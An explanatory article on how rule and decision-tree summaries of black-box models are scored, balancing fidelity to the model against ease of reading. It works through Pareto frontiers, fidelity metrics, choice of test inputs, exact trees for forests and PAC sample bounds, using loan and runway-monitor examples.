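# Scoring a rule or tree that summarises a model: fidelity to the model against ease of reading

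## What a rule or tree summary is and why it gets two scores

A rule or tree summary is a small, readable model that imitates a large, unreadable one. A neural network computes its output with hundreds of numerical parameters or many more, and a person who studies them learns little about how the network behaves. A summary replaces them with a few tests on named variables, such as whether a loan applicant is under 30, that usually give the same output as the network. Researchers give the summary two scores, one for how often it agrees with the original model and one for how easily a person can read it.

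The original model is a black box, meaning that someone can give it inputs and observe its outputs but cannot read it. Sometimes the owner keeps the internals private, and sometimes they are open to inspection but don't help anyone understand the model. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributes this difficulty in neural networks partly to the number of parameters and partly to how they interact. The effect of one input often depends on the values of the others, and the intermediate quantities inside the network may not correspond to any named concept in the subject. The literature also calls the summary a surrogate or an interpretation.

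It is often better to train a readable model than to summarise an unreadable one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes transparency, where people can inspect the model's own structure, from explainability, where a separate algorithm explains the model's outputs, possibly using only query access. Rule and tree summaries are a form of explainability. They are useful when the unreadable model predicts better than any readable alternative, or when it is already in use and someone has to account for its outputs. Vidal and Ferry also warn that such explanations can mislead, which is a good reason to score them.

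### Four forms of summary

Suppose a bank's model approves or denies loans from age, monthly income, credit score and number of dependents. A decision tree starts with one test and sends each applicant down a branch to the next, until the branch ends in an output:

```
age under 30:    approve if income is at least 6,000, otherwise deny
age 30 or over:  approve if credit score is at least 500, otherwise deny
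```

A decision diagram is a tree whose branches may rejoin. Here both age groups can arrive at the same income test, Q:

```
age under 30:    deny if there are 3 or more dependents, otherwise go to Q
age 30 or over:  go to Q  (Q: approve if income is at least 6,000, otherwise deny)
```

The diagram has three decision nodes (age, dependents, Q). A tree with the same outputs would have to carry Q twice, which makes four.

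In an ordered rule list, the first rule that fits an applicant settles the matter, so nobody can read the second rule correctly without remembering that the first one failed:

```
1. if age is under 30, deny
2. otherwise, approve if income is at least 6,000, and deny if it is not
```

An unordered rule set drops the sequence. Each rule holds on its own, although rules that overlap and give different outputs need some way to break the tie:

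```
approve if age is 30 or over and income is at least 6,000
approve if credit score is at least 700  (deny if neither rule applies)
```

All four examples cover every applicant the bank could ever see. Other methods explain one output at a time. LIME, a well-known example, makes altered copies of a single input, records the black-box model's outputs on them, and fits a small model to the results, with most weight on the copies closest to the original. The explanation only has to hold for inputs near the original. "Under 30, therefore denied" could be flawless for applicants who resemble one 24-year-old on a low income, but badly wrong for 28-year-olds on high incomes. A summary of the whole model has to match the black-box model everywhere while staying small, which creates the tension between agreement and readability.

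### Three diagrams of one runway monitor

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network estimates the distance to the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft should stay within 2.5 metres of that line. A separate monitoring module takes the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting position as inputs, and outputs "alert" if the camera system should not be trusted under those conditions and "no alert" if it should.

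The black-box model here is the monitoring module, not the camera network. The module is itself a decision tree with more than 800 nodes, which the researchers trained on data from 200 simulated runs. A tree is readable in principle, but this one is too large to read in practice, and the method only queries it.

Torfah and colleagues show three decision diagrams that summarise the module. Call them A, B and C.

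| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Correctness is measured here by fidelity, the share of sampled inputs on which the diagram and the module give the same output, though other measures are possible. Fidelity measures agreement with the module, not with the facts about the camera. If the module wrongly relies on the camera at dusk, a diagram that repeats the mistake scores higher. A's fidelity of 0.61 is not impressive, since a coin flip between two outputs would agree with the module half the time.

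The explainability score is calculated from the diagram's structure. It rises when the diagram leaves permitted nodes unused and when it relies on variables the user prefers. In their conference slides, Torfah and colleagues give time of day a preference weight of 4, starting position 2, and clouds and rain 1 each. A's score of 0.95 was therefore calculated without involving any human reader.

Diagram C is short enough to put into words. The camera is trustworthy at any hour if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, and only in the morning if it starts further out but within 2.5 metres. Beyond 2.5 metres, the camera is not trustworthy. Clouds don't affect the result. A reader who knows these rules can predict the output of an 800-node tree on about nine in ten sampled inputs.

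### Domination and the frontier

One summary dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. If c is correctness and e is explainability, a summary scoring (c′, e′) dominates one scoring (c, e) when c ≤ c′, e ≤ e′, and the two pairs differ.

None of the three diagrams dominates another. B scores 0.04 higher than C on correctness but 0.18 lower on explainability. C scores 0.29 higher than A on correctness but 0.06 lower on explainability. C would dominate a fourth diagram, D, at (0.85, 0.80), so nobody who cares only about these two scores would have a reason to pick D. Neither A nor B would dominate D, because A is less correct than D and B is less explainable.

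A summary is Pareto-optimal if no other summary in the class being considered dominates it. The frontier is the set of score pairs that the Pareto-optimal summaries achieve. The score pairs of A, B and C are all on the frontier for the runway problem, as are those of other diagrams that Torfah and colleagues found. Two different diagrams can have the same score pair, in which case the frontier contains that pair once and the scores give no basis for choosing between the diagrams.

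Whether a summary is Pareto-optimal depends on the class under consideration. Torfah and colleagues fix the class before the search starts. It contains decision diagrams built from a set list of tests, with a set limit on the number of nodes. If someone adds a test to the list, a diagram that was Pareto-optimal may no longer be.

### Why the scores pull against each other

Fidelity and ease of reading conflict along the frontier by definition, because the frontier excludes any summary that another beats on both scores. We still need to explain why the frontier usually has more than one point, meaning that no single summary scores best on both.

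A toy network from Craven's thesis is small enough to settle this by hand. It has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are switched on add up to more than 9. Three rules reproduce it exactly. The output is "yes" if

- x1, x2 and x3 are on, or
- x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off, or
- x1 and x3 are on and x5 is off.

There are only 32 possible inputs, so the fidelity of smaller rule sets is easy to calculate. The figures below give the best fidelity possible for a rule set of each size. Each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", any input that no rule covers gets a "no", and all 32 inputs count equally.

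| Rules allowed | Best fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 93.75% |
| 3 | 100% |

Each extra rule lets the summary match the model on inputs that the shorter set had to get wrong. The best achievable fidelity cannot fall as more rules are allowed, because someone allowed three rules can still use any two-rule set. It stops rising once the summary matches the model exactly, or as closely as its class permits. If readability means fewer rules, all four rows are on the frontier.

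The same kind of table gets much longer for a real black-box model. In the runway benchmark, the tests divide the day into three periods, the clouds into six types and the starting position into four bands, which makes 72 combinations. A table with 72 rows would match the module as closely as those divisions allow, but it would be too long to be much of a summary. Torfah and colleagues give the general reason, which is that people tend to use neural networks on problems where the function to be learned is complicated and has no simple model.

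Improving one score doesn't always worsen the other. For example, a clumsy rule set for Craven's network might have two rules: "yes" if x1, x2, x3 and x4 are on, and "yes" if x1, x2 and x3 are on and x4 is off. The rules differ only in x4, which has a weight of zero. Together they contain eight conditions and reach 87.5% fidelity. The first two of Craven's rules contain six conditions and reach 93.75%, so they are both shorter and more faithful. The clumsy set is dominated, and a dominated summary can always be improved on one score without worsening the other, and often on both. Algorithms that build a tree one test at a time, without revisiting earlier choices, can easily produce dominated summaries. When a paper reports improving fidelity and simplicity together, the earlier summary was probably some way short of the frontier.

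Changing the class of rules can also shorten a summary without lowering its fidelity. If rules of the form "at least two of the following" are allowed, a single rule describes Craven's network with full fidelity: x1 is on, and at least two of "x2 on", "x3 on" and "x5 off" hold. The old class needed three rules, but a reader may not find the single rule easier to understand.

### From TREPAN to two separate objectives

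Rule extraction from neural networks goes back to 1988, when Stephen Gallant published a routine for explaining the inferences of a simple network. Many later methods derived rules for each unit of the network and then combined them. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree without examining the network's internal workings. It treats the network as an oracle that will label any input, and builds the tree from those labels.

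An ordinary tree learner runs short of data because each split leaves fewer training examples for the next. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and has the network label them, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before every split. To choose which node to expand, it estimates the fraction of inputs that reach each node, multiplies this by the rate at which the tree and network disagree there, and picks the node with the largest product. Its splits may take the form "at least m of these n conditions". In some domains only a very large tree would describe the network with high fidelity, so TREPAN has a size limit that trades fidelity for ease of reading. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15 internal nodes.

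On four data sets, the trees TREPAN extracted agreed with their networks on between 85.7% (DNA promoters) and 95.9% (congressional votes) of test examples. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted nodes and symbols instead. The two counts do not always agree. On a heart-disease data set, TREPAN's trees averaged fewer internal nodes than those of C4.5, a standard learner that builds trees straight from the data (11.8 against 17.5), but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5). On a protein-coding data set, TREPAN's trees were smaller on both counts, with 10 nodes and 36 symbols against 155 of each for C4.5, and matched the true labels slightly more often (91.4% against 90.3%). C4.5 was not trying to imitate a network, so these results do not compare fidelity, but they do show that a large tree can be far from the best available trade-off between size and accuracy.

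Andrews, Diederich and Tickle supplied the field's early marking scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). It had four criteria, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines as follows:

- Fidelity is agreement with the network.
- Accuracy is agreement with the true answers.
- Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify test examples alike.
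- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Zhou argued that accuracy and fidelity cannot both be goals, because wherever the network is wrong, a rule must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. For someone who wants to understand the network, Zhou would drop accuracy. That leaves a tension between fidelity and comprehensibility, with consistency as a third criterion. Some later work still measures consistency. *CGXplain* (2023), a method for extracting rules from deep networks, scores its results on stability as well as on alignment with the network and complexity.

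Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk (2006) kept the objectives separate before Torfah and colleagues did. In *Rule extraction from a neural network by hierarchical multiobjective genetic algorithm*, they evolved populations of rule sets, compared them by domination on coverage, error and complexity, and gave the user the undominated ones. They objected to a single weighted score because anyone who changed their mind about the weights had to run the evolution again. (They call their approach "global" because it treats the network as a black box, whereas current writers mostly use the word for explanations of the whole model.) But a genetic algorithm can only report the best rule sets it found, and it can't guarantee that no better ones exist.

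The 2021 formulation adds that assurance. The user specifies a class of summaries, a set of sampled inputs with the black-box model's outputs, a correctness measure and an explainability measure. A constraint solver then returns one summary for every point on the frontier and proves that, on those samples, no summary in the class matches a returned one on both measures and beats it on at least one.

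## Scoring how well the summary reproduces the model's outputs

Torfah and colleagues name precision, recall and F1 as alternatives to fidelity. These measures can rank the same two summaries in opposite orders, so the choice of measure affects which summaries are on the frontier.

Write f for the black-box model, g for the summary and n for the number of inputs in the test.

```
fidelity = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / n
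```

The misclassification rate is one minus fidelity. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) distinguish fidelity measured on a sample from probabilistic fidelity, the probability that f and g agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. With enough inputs from that distribution, the measured fidelity comes close to the probability.

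### When one output is rare

Suppose a model outputs "no" on 95 of 100 inputs and "yes" on the other five. A summary that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 0.95, although it contains no information about when the model outputs "yes". A second summary predicts "yes" on ten inputs, including four of the model's five. It agrees with the model on those four and on 89 of the "no" inputs, so its fidelity is only 0.93.

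Precision and recall separate the two. Recall on "yes" is the share of the model's "yes" inputs on which the summary also says "yes". Precision on "yes" is the share of the summary's "yes" inputs on which the model agrees. F1 combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Score | Always "no" | "Yes" on ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Recall on "yes" | 0 | 0.80 |
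| Precision on "yes" | undefined | 0.40 |
| F1 on "yes" | 0 (by convention) | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

All of these scores have to compare the summary's outputs with the model's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work that calculates fidelity for each class against either the true labels or the model's outputs, but only the second version measures how well the summary imitates the model.

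A summary can have high recall and still assign many labels that the model did not. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) tests FLEX, a method for classifiers that can attach several labels to one input. FLEX summarises the classifier by giving each variable a positive or negative weight for each label, rather than by building a tree or a set of rules. On a genomics data set called Genbase, FLEX found every label assigned by each of the six classifiers tested (recall 1.00), but 42% to 76% of the labels it assigned were ones the classifier had not (precision 0.579 to 0.245).

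Cohen's kappa, the last row of the table, deducts the agreement that would arise by chance:

```
kappa = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)
```

Here p_obs is the fidelity, and p_exp is the agreement expected if the model and the summary gave their outputs independently, each at its own rate. For the summary that always says "no", p_exp is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which equals its fidelity, so kappa is 0. For the other summary, p_exp is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, and kappa is 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.50.

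The correction for chance agreement can be large. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. They agreed on 82.3% of one group of cases, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 70.7% of another, with a kappa of 0.36.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as a probability of copying. If a summary copies the model's output with probability p and otherwise picks an output at random, at the same rates as the model, its kappa is p. This interpretation works only if the summary gives each output as often as the model does. In the example above, the second summary gives "yes" twice as often as the model, so the two must disagree on at least five inputs, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.09 / 0.14 = 0.64. *Quantifying task-relevant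 representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general upper limit on kappa of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) for two yes/no variables whose rates of "yes" differ by d. (The paper applies it to whether two observers are right or wrong, but the algebra is the same.) Kappa is also undefined when the model and the summary both give the same single output for every input.

Verbal labels for kappa values deserve little weight. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) lists a scale that labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, but calls the interpretation somewhat arbitrary and cites another view that anything below 0.60 indicates significant disagreement. Precision and recall on the rare output are easier to act on because they show which kind of mistake the summary makes.

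### Numerical outputs, unequal inputs and single rules

If the model outputs a number, such as a price or a probability, exact agreement is too strict a test. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) uses the misclassification rate for categories and root mean squared error (RMSE) for numbers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses R², which compares the summary's squared error with the error from always guessing the model's average output.

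```
RMSE = √( Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / n )
R²   = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²
```

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the model's mean output, and a negative value is worse than that. If the model outputs 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four inputs and the summary outputs 12, 18, 33 and 37, the squared errors add up to 26, so RMSE is about 2.5 and R² is 1 − 26/500 = 0.95. If the model's outputs were instead 22, 24, 26 and 28 and the summary missed by the same amounts, RMSE would not change, but R² would be 1 − 26/20 = −0.3. RMSE is in the units of the output, which helps if the reader knows how large an error matters. R² is more useful for comparing problems with different units, but it depends on how much the model's output varies over the chosen inputs.

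Turning probabilities into yes/no outputs before scoring can also mislead. With a cut-off of 0.5, a model output of 0.51 and a summary output of 0.49 count as a disagreement, while outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement.

Some disagreements matter more than others. Weighted agreement gives each input a weight w(x):

```
weighted agreement = (sum of w(x) over inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / (sum of w(x) over all inputs)
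```

If a summary matches a bank's model on nine of ten applicants, its fidelity is 0.9. If the bank weights applicants by loan size, and the mismatched applicant wants a loan five times as large as each of the others, fidelity drops to 9/14, or 0.64. For LIME-style explanations of a single output, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos weight each squared error by exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

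A single rule is scored by its coverage, the share of inputs that meet its conditions, and its precision, the share of those inputs on which the model gives the rule's output. Each leaf of a decision tree is such a rule, and State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, call its precision the fidelity at the leaf. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the fidelity of the whole tree is the sum of coverage times precision over its leaves. For example, a tree whose three leaves have coverages of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and precisions of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.50 has a fidelity of about 0.95, but for applicants in the third leaf it matches the model only half the time. A tree used to explain individual decisions should therefore show the precision next to each leaf.

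### Why label accuracy is not fidelity

Papers sometimes report only a summary's label accuracy, meaning how often it matches the true answers. Label accuracy does not measure fidelity because, as Zhou pointed out, a summary that corrects the model's mistakes becomes more accurate but less faithful to the model.

Label accuracies do put a limit on fidelity. Let the model be right on a share a of the inputs and the summary on a smaller share b of the same inputs, with d = a − b. The inputs that both get right make up at most b. The model is therefore right and the summary wrong on at least a − b = d of the inputs. On each of those, one output is the true answer and the other is not, so the outputs differ. Model and summary disagree on at least a share d, and

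```
fidelity ≤ 1 − d
```

The same argument works with the roles swapped if the summary is the more accurate of the two.

For example, a bank might know the right decision for 200 past applicants. Its model is right on 184 of them (0.92) and the summary on 160 (0.80). There must be at least 24 applicants on whom only the model is right, so fidelity cannot exceed 0.88. When there are only two possible outputs, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) gives the minimum fidelity as |a + b − 1|, where a and b are the two accuracies. The minimum here is 0.72, so the true fidelity could be anywhere between 0.72 and 0.88.

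The limit can be used to check published results. If a table lists label accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80 and a fidelity of 0.90, the figures come from different inputs or one of them is wrong. But fidelity can vary widely when the accuracies are equal. Two yes/no classifiers that are each right 70% of the time could agree on every input or on as few as 40% of them.

### Which inputs to test on

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with a monthly income of at least 6,000, and the summary puts the threshold at 5,500. Their outputs differ only for incomes from 5,500 up to 6,000, so fidelity depends on the share of test inputs in that range. The shares of real applicants given below are invented.

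| Test inputs | Share in the gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out real applicants | 12% | 0.88 |
| Random incomes from 0 to 20,000 | 2.5% | 0.975 |
| Random incomes within 1,000 of the model's threshold | 25% | 0.75 |
| Applicants at a new branch in a poorer area | 20% | 0.80 |

Held-out real data are the natural choice for estimating how often the summary will match the model on the people the bank sees. Random points over the input ranges test the whole space evenly, including regions where real cases are rare. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies how to copy a model by querying it, reports both kinds of score for this reason. Torfah and colleagues assume that the user cannot access the model's training or test data, so they sample from the input space.

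When the variables depend on each other, many random points will be impossible combinations of values. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives the example of a pregnant male patient. Such inputs can raise or lower a summary's fidelity score even though the cases never arise in practice. A regular grid has the further problem that its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten values per variable make 100 points with two variables and ten billion with ten. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) scores a tree on a grid in a two-variable illustration but advises against doing so in general.

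Testing on points near the model's decision boundary, where its output changes, helps distinguish two summaries that both score close to 1 elsewhere. Scores on these points are usually lower and do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

Fidelity also depends on the size of the region where it is measured. Poyiadzi and colleagues drew points from circles of different sizes around one input to a neural network and fitted a linear summary to each set. Agreement with the network tended to fall as the circles grew, and the weight on one variable changed sign. A fidelity of 0.95 measured close to one applicant therefore can't be compared with 0.90 measured over all applicants.

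A shifted population can do more damage than the bank example suggests. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, consider two variables, x1 and x2, that are perfectly correlated in the available data. The model says "yes" when x2 is at least 0. The summary says "yes" when x1 is at least 0. Fidelity is perfect, and further held-out data from the same population would never expose the mistake. If the two variables become independent in a new population, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 0.5. (Structural similarity, which compares the variables that model and summary use, would have caught this.)

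Their remedy is to choose the summary with the smallest worst-case error over a set of shifted populations, each of which changes a few variables by a small amount. On data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, they found that these summaries lost much less fidelity under shifts than those of earlier methods, and had equal or higher fidelity on the original population.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a less artificial case. It trained a linear summary to imitate a neural network on Californian housing data, then tested it on the highest-income and lowest-income tenths of homes. The fidelity score stayed stable on the highest tenth but fell to 0.289 on the lowest, where the network's behaviour was far from linear. Anyone with data on subgroups can run this check before a shift happens by scoring the summary on each subgroup separately.

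### Why the fitting data flatter the summary

A tree with a separate leaf for every input in its fitting data has a fidelity of 1 on those data. It would have the same score if the model's outputs were coin flips, but it would then match the model's outputs on new inputs only half the time. Smaller summaries also fit chance patterns to some degree, though less, so fidelity is usually higher on the fitting data than on new inputs.

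*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) imitates a simulator of human physiology with a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined. On the fitting data, the forest's R² was between 0.993 and 0.99997 for every output, which the paper calls uninformative for a forest grown to this size. It therefore adds two estimates on unseen data. One scores the trees on rows left out of their own training samples, and the other withholds entire simulated runs. The second is stricter. Holding out rows at random is not enough when the data come in groups, because two rows from the same run can be nearly identical, and a forest fitted to one can easily predict the other.

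In-sample scores mislead most when only one of the methods being compared gets them. White compares FLEX with decision trees and with Lasso, a linear method that keeps only some of the variables. The methods are scored by AUC, the chance that the summary gives a random input with the label a higher score than a random input without it, so guessing gets 0.5. White fitted FLEX to the classifiers' outputs on the test data and scored it on the same data. The trees and Lasso were fitted to the training data, so their scores on the test data were out-of-sample.

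| Data set | FLEX, all variables (in-sample) | Tree at its best (out-of-sample) | Larger tree (out-of-sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.969 | 0.858, about 3 variables | 0.764, about 20 variables |
| Yeast | 0.964 | 0.828, about 6 variables | 0.741, about 50 variables |

White acknowledges the difference in procedure but still concludes that FLEX is robust to the number of variables allowed and that trees are "budget-brittle". The experiment can't support that contrast. The trees got worse as they grew because they had overfitted the training data, which only shows up on unseen data. A tree scored on the data it was fitted to would normally keep improving as it grew, just as FLEX did. FLEX could easily overfit too. On a data set of emails, it has 1,001 variables and an average of only 64 positive examples per label, so some of its near-perfect AUC of 0.995 could be due to chance.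 Some of FLEX's lead may be real, but these figures don't show how much.

The paper's other main comparison, between FLEX and a variant that treats each label separately, is fairer because White scored both in-sample. But in-sample scoring may inflate one score more than the other.

This mistake is easy to avoid when the test inputs can be artificial. Unlike label accuracy, fidelity can be measured on new cases without finding out the true answers. The user needs only the model's outputs, and can get these for as many new inputs as they are able to query.

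### Agreement on every possible input

The strictest correctness requirement is that g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, which leaves no choice about which inputs to test. It is easy to meet if the number of inputs is finite and the tree can be any size. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that a tree with one leaf for each combination of d yes/no variables is guaranteed perfect fidelity. Such a tree has 2^d leaves, more than a million for 20 variables, so the important question is how small an exact tree can be.

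Vidal and colleagues showed how to convert a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, in which many trees vote on the output, into a single decision tree that gives the same output on every input. The tree is provably as small as possible, in depth or in number of leaves. Their method uses the thresholds inside the ensemble, so it needs more than the query access that a black-box model allows. Queries alone could not prove that the tree and the model match over continuous inputs, because the model might behave differently at an untested point.

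The thresholds cut the input space into boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant inside each box. Seven variables with nine thresholds each give ten million boxes. The algorithm searches for the best tree for a region of these boxes. If the output is the same throughout the region, a single leaf is enough. Otherwise, the algorithm considers ways to split the region in two, finds the best tree for each half, and keeps the split that gives the smallest tree. It stores each answer because different sequences of splits can lead to the same region, and it uses bounds to skip splits that cannot give a smaller tree.

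The resulting tree is never deeper than the combined depths of the trees in the ensemble. A tree within that limit can be built by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the combined tree, and so on. An input that reaches the bottom has passed through every tree, so all the votes are known. For ten trees of depth three, the limit is 30. The shallowest exact trees in the experiments had an average depth of 9.3.

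Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. The same proof shows that even checking whether a proposed tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard. Vidal and Ferry explain that two single trees are easy to check against each other by comparing their leaves. If a leaf of one tree overlaps a leaf of the other, their outputs must match, and trees with 50 and 100 leaves have only 5,000 pairs to check. An ensemble's output depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree, so ten trees with eight leaves each have 8^10 combinations, just over a billion, although many are contradictory.

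Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The figures below are average leaf counts. The last column is for the shallowest exact tree after they removed every split that had no training data on one side.

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, least depth | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
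| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 450.9 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 227.1 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

The size of a tree that exactly reproduces a forest's outputs varies widely between datasets. For HTRU2, a tree with about 12 leaves matches the forest on every input, and most people could read it. For breast cancer, the smallest possible exact tree has 890 leaves. These forests were also small. *PACE* (2026), a later paper on compressing ensembles, also warns that an exact tree may remain large in practice.

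Pruning makes the trees much smaller but removes the guarantee that they match the forests. Vidal and colleagues report that average label accuracy hardly moved, from 0.804 to 0.803, but this does not show how often the two still agree. A change in accuracy gives only a minimum for the share of outputs that changed. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so at least 0.7% of the outputs on test data must have changed. On the seeds data, accuracy stayed at 0.790 but the F1 score moved from 0.479 to 0.481, so some outputs changed there too. A direct fidelity figure would have been more informative.

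Vidal and Ferry describe methods that compromise between matching the model on a finite sample and matching it everywhere. These methods require identical outputs only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that resemble the real data. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) guarantees identical outputs on every input, but it produces a smaller ensemble instead of a single tree. It drops some of the original trees and reweights the rest. Vidal and Ferry explain how this works despite the enormous number of inputs to match. An algorithm searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble differs from the original, adds it as a constraint, and solves for the trees and weights again, stopping when no such input exists. The smaller ensemble may still be too large to read.

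## How many queries the correctness score needs

Someone who can only query the black-box model has to estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs. If they pick the summary before drawing the sample, the estimate has the same kind of sampling error as an opinion poll. With samples of 333 inputs, a summary that matches the model on 90% of all inputs will score between about 0.87 and 0.93 in 95% of samples.

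Using the same sample to choose the summary is riskier. Suppose 1,000 summaries each match the model on 80% of inputs and make mistakes independently. If someone scores them all on the same 100 inputs, the best will more likely than not score 0.92 or higher, but it will fall back to about 0.80 on new inputs. Real summaries of one model share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a search may consider hundreds of thousands of summaries, which increases it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) found that collecting new inputs while a tree grows greatly reduced this kind of overfitting in larger trees.

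### Tolerance and failure probability

The usual way to account for the search is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, an idea that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The tolerance ε is how far the chosen summary may fall short of the target. The failure probability δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the summary falls short by more than ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* why neither can be zero. δ must be positive because a random sample could consist of the same input over and over, and ε must be positive because even a good sample misses some fine detail.

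Torfah and colleagues take two bounds from this textbook. Here, |E| is the number of summaries in the class and n is the number of queries.

```
exact-match bound:   n ≥ ln(|E| / δ) / ε
general bound:       n ≥ 2 ln(2|E| / δ) / ε²
```

The exact-match bound assumes that some summary in the class gives the same output as the model on every input. It has no disagreements on any sample, so the top-scoring summary has none either. A bad summary is one that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of all inputs. The chance that it agrees with the model on all n random inputs is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The class contains at most |E| bad summaries, so the chance that any of them agrees on all n is at most |E|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

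The general bound drops the assumption that some summary agrees with the model everywhere, so the scores of all the summaries have to be accurate. For one summary chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is off by more than t to 2e^(−2nt²). Adding up this chance over the whole class and setting t = ε/2 gives the bound. The tolerance is halved because the errors in two scores can add up. The top-scoring summary may score ε/2 too high while the truly best summary scores ε/2 too low, which leaves the top-scoring one up to ε worse.

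The two bounds also give different guarantees. If the class contains an exact match for the model, the chosen summary has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. Otherwise, its fidelity is only guaranteed to be within ε of the best in the class, which may itself be poor. If the best diagram in the class matches the model on 70% of inputs, the general bound with ε = 0.05 guarantees 65%. Torfah and colleagues acknowledge that a near-optimal summary need not be close to the model.

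Enlarging the class of summaries adds relatively few queries. With ε = 0.05, doubling the number of summaries adds 14 queries to the exact-match bound and about 555 to the general one. Halving the tolerance ε has a larger effect, doubling the exact-match bound and quadrupling the general one. Both bounds require independent random inputs, and the guarantee holds only for the distribution those inputs come from.

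### The 333 samples in the runway case

For the runway monitor, Torfah and colleagues used the exact-match bound with ε = δ = 0.05 and drew 333 samples. These figures imply that ln(|E|/0.05) = 333 × 0.05 = 16.65, so |E| is about 850,000 diagrams. Their second run, with ε = 0.03 and 555 samples, implies the same number.

This count looks too low. A diagram with seven decision nodes can test the clouds first and then test the starting position separately under each of the six cloud types. With four position bands, it can assign either output to each of 24 combinations, so this arrangement alone allows 2^24, or 16.8 million, different summaries. The error has little effect on the number of samples needed, because the exact-match bound depends on the logarithm of the count and requires 393 samples for a class of 16.8 million.

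The exact-match assumption matters far more. For 850,000 diagrams, the general bound gives

```
2 × ln(2 × 850,000 / 0.05) / 0.05²  ≈  13,900
```

which is about 42 times as many samples as Torfah and colleagues used. With 333 samples, the general bound guarantees only that the chosen diagram is within 0.32 of the best one. The actual shortfall is probably much smaller, because the bound counts every diagram as a separate chance to be fooled, even though many of them give nearly the same outputs. But the advertised tolerance of 0.05 depends on the assumption.

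### Does any small diagram match the module exactly?

The module is a tree with more than 800 nodes, and the diagrams have at most seven. This difference in size doesn't rule out an exact match, since a large tree can have many redundant splits. The tests are a bigger obstacle because they divide the day only at 8am, noon and 6pm, and the starting position only at 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres. If the module changes its output at 10am or at 1.2 metres, no diagram built from these tests can reproduce it, whatever its size.

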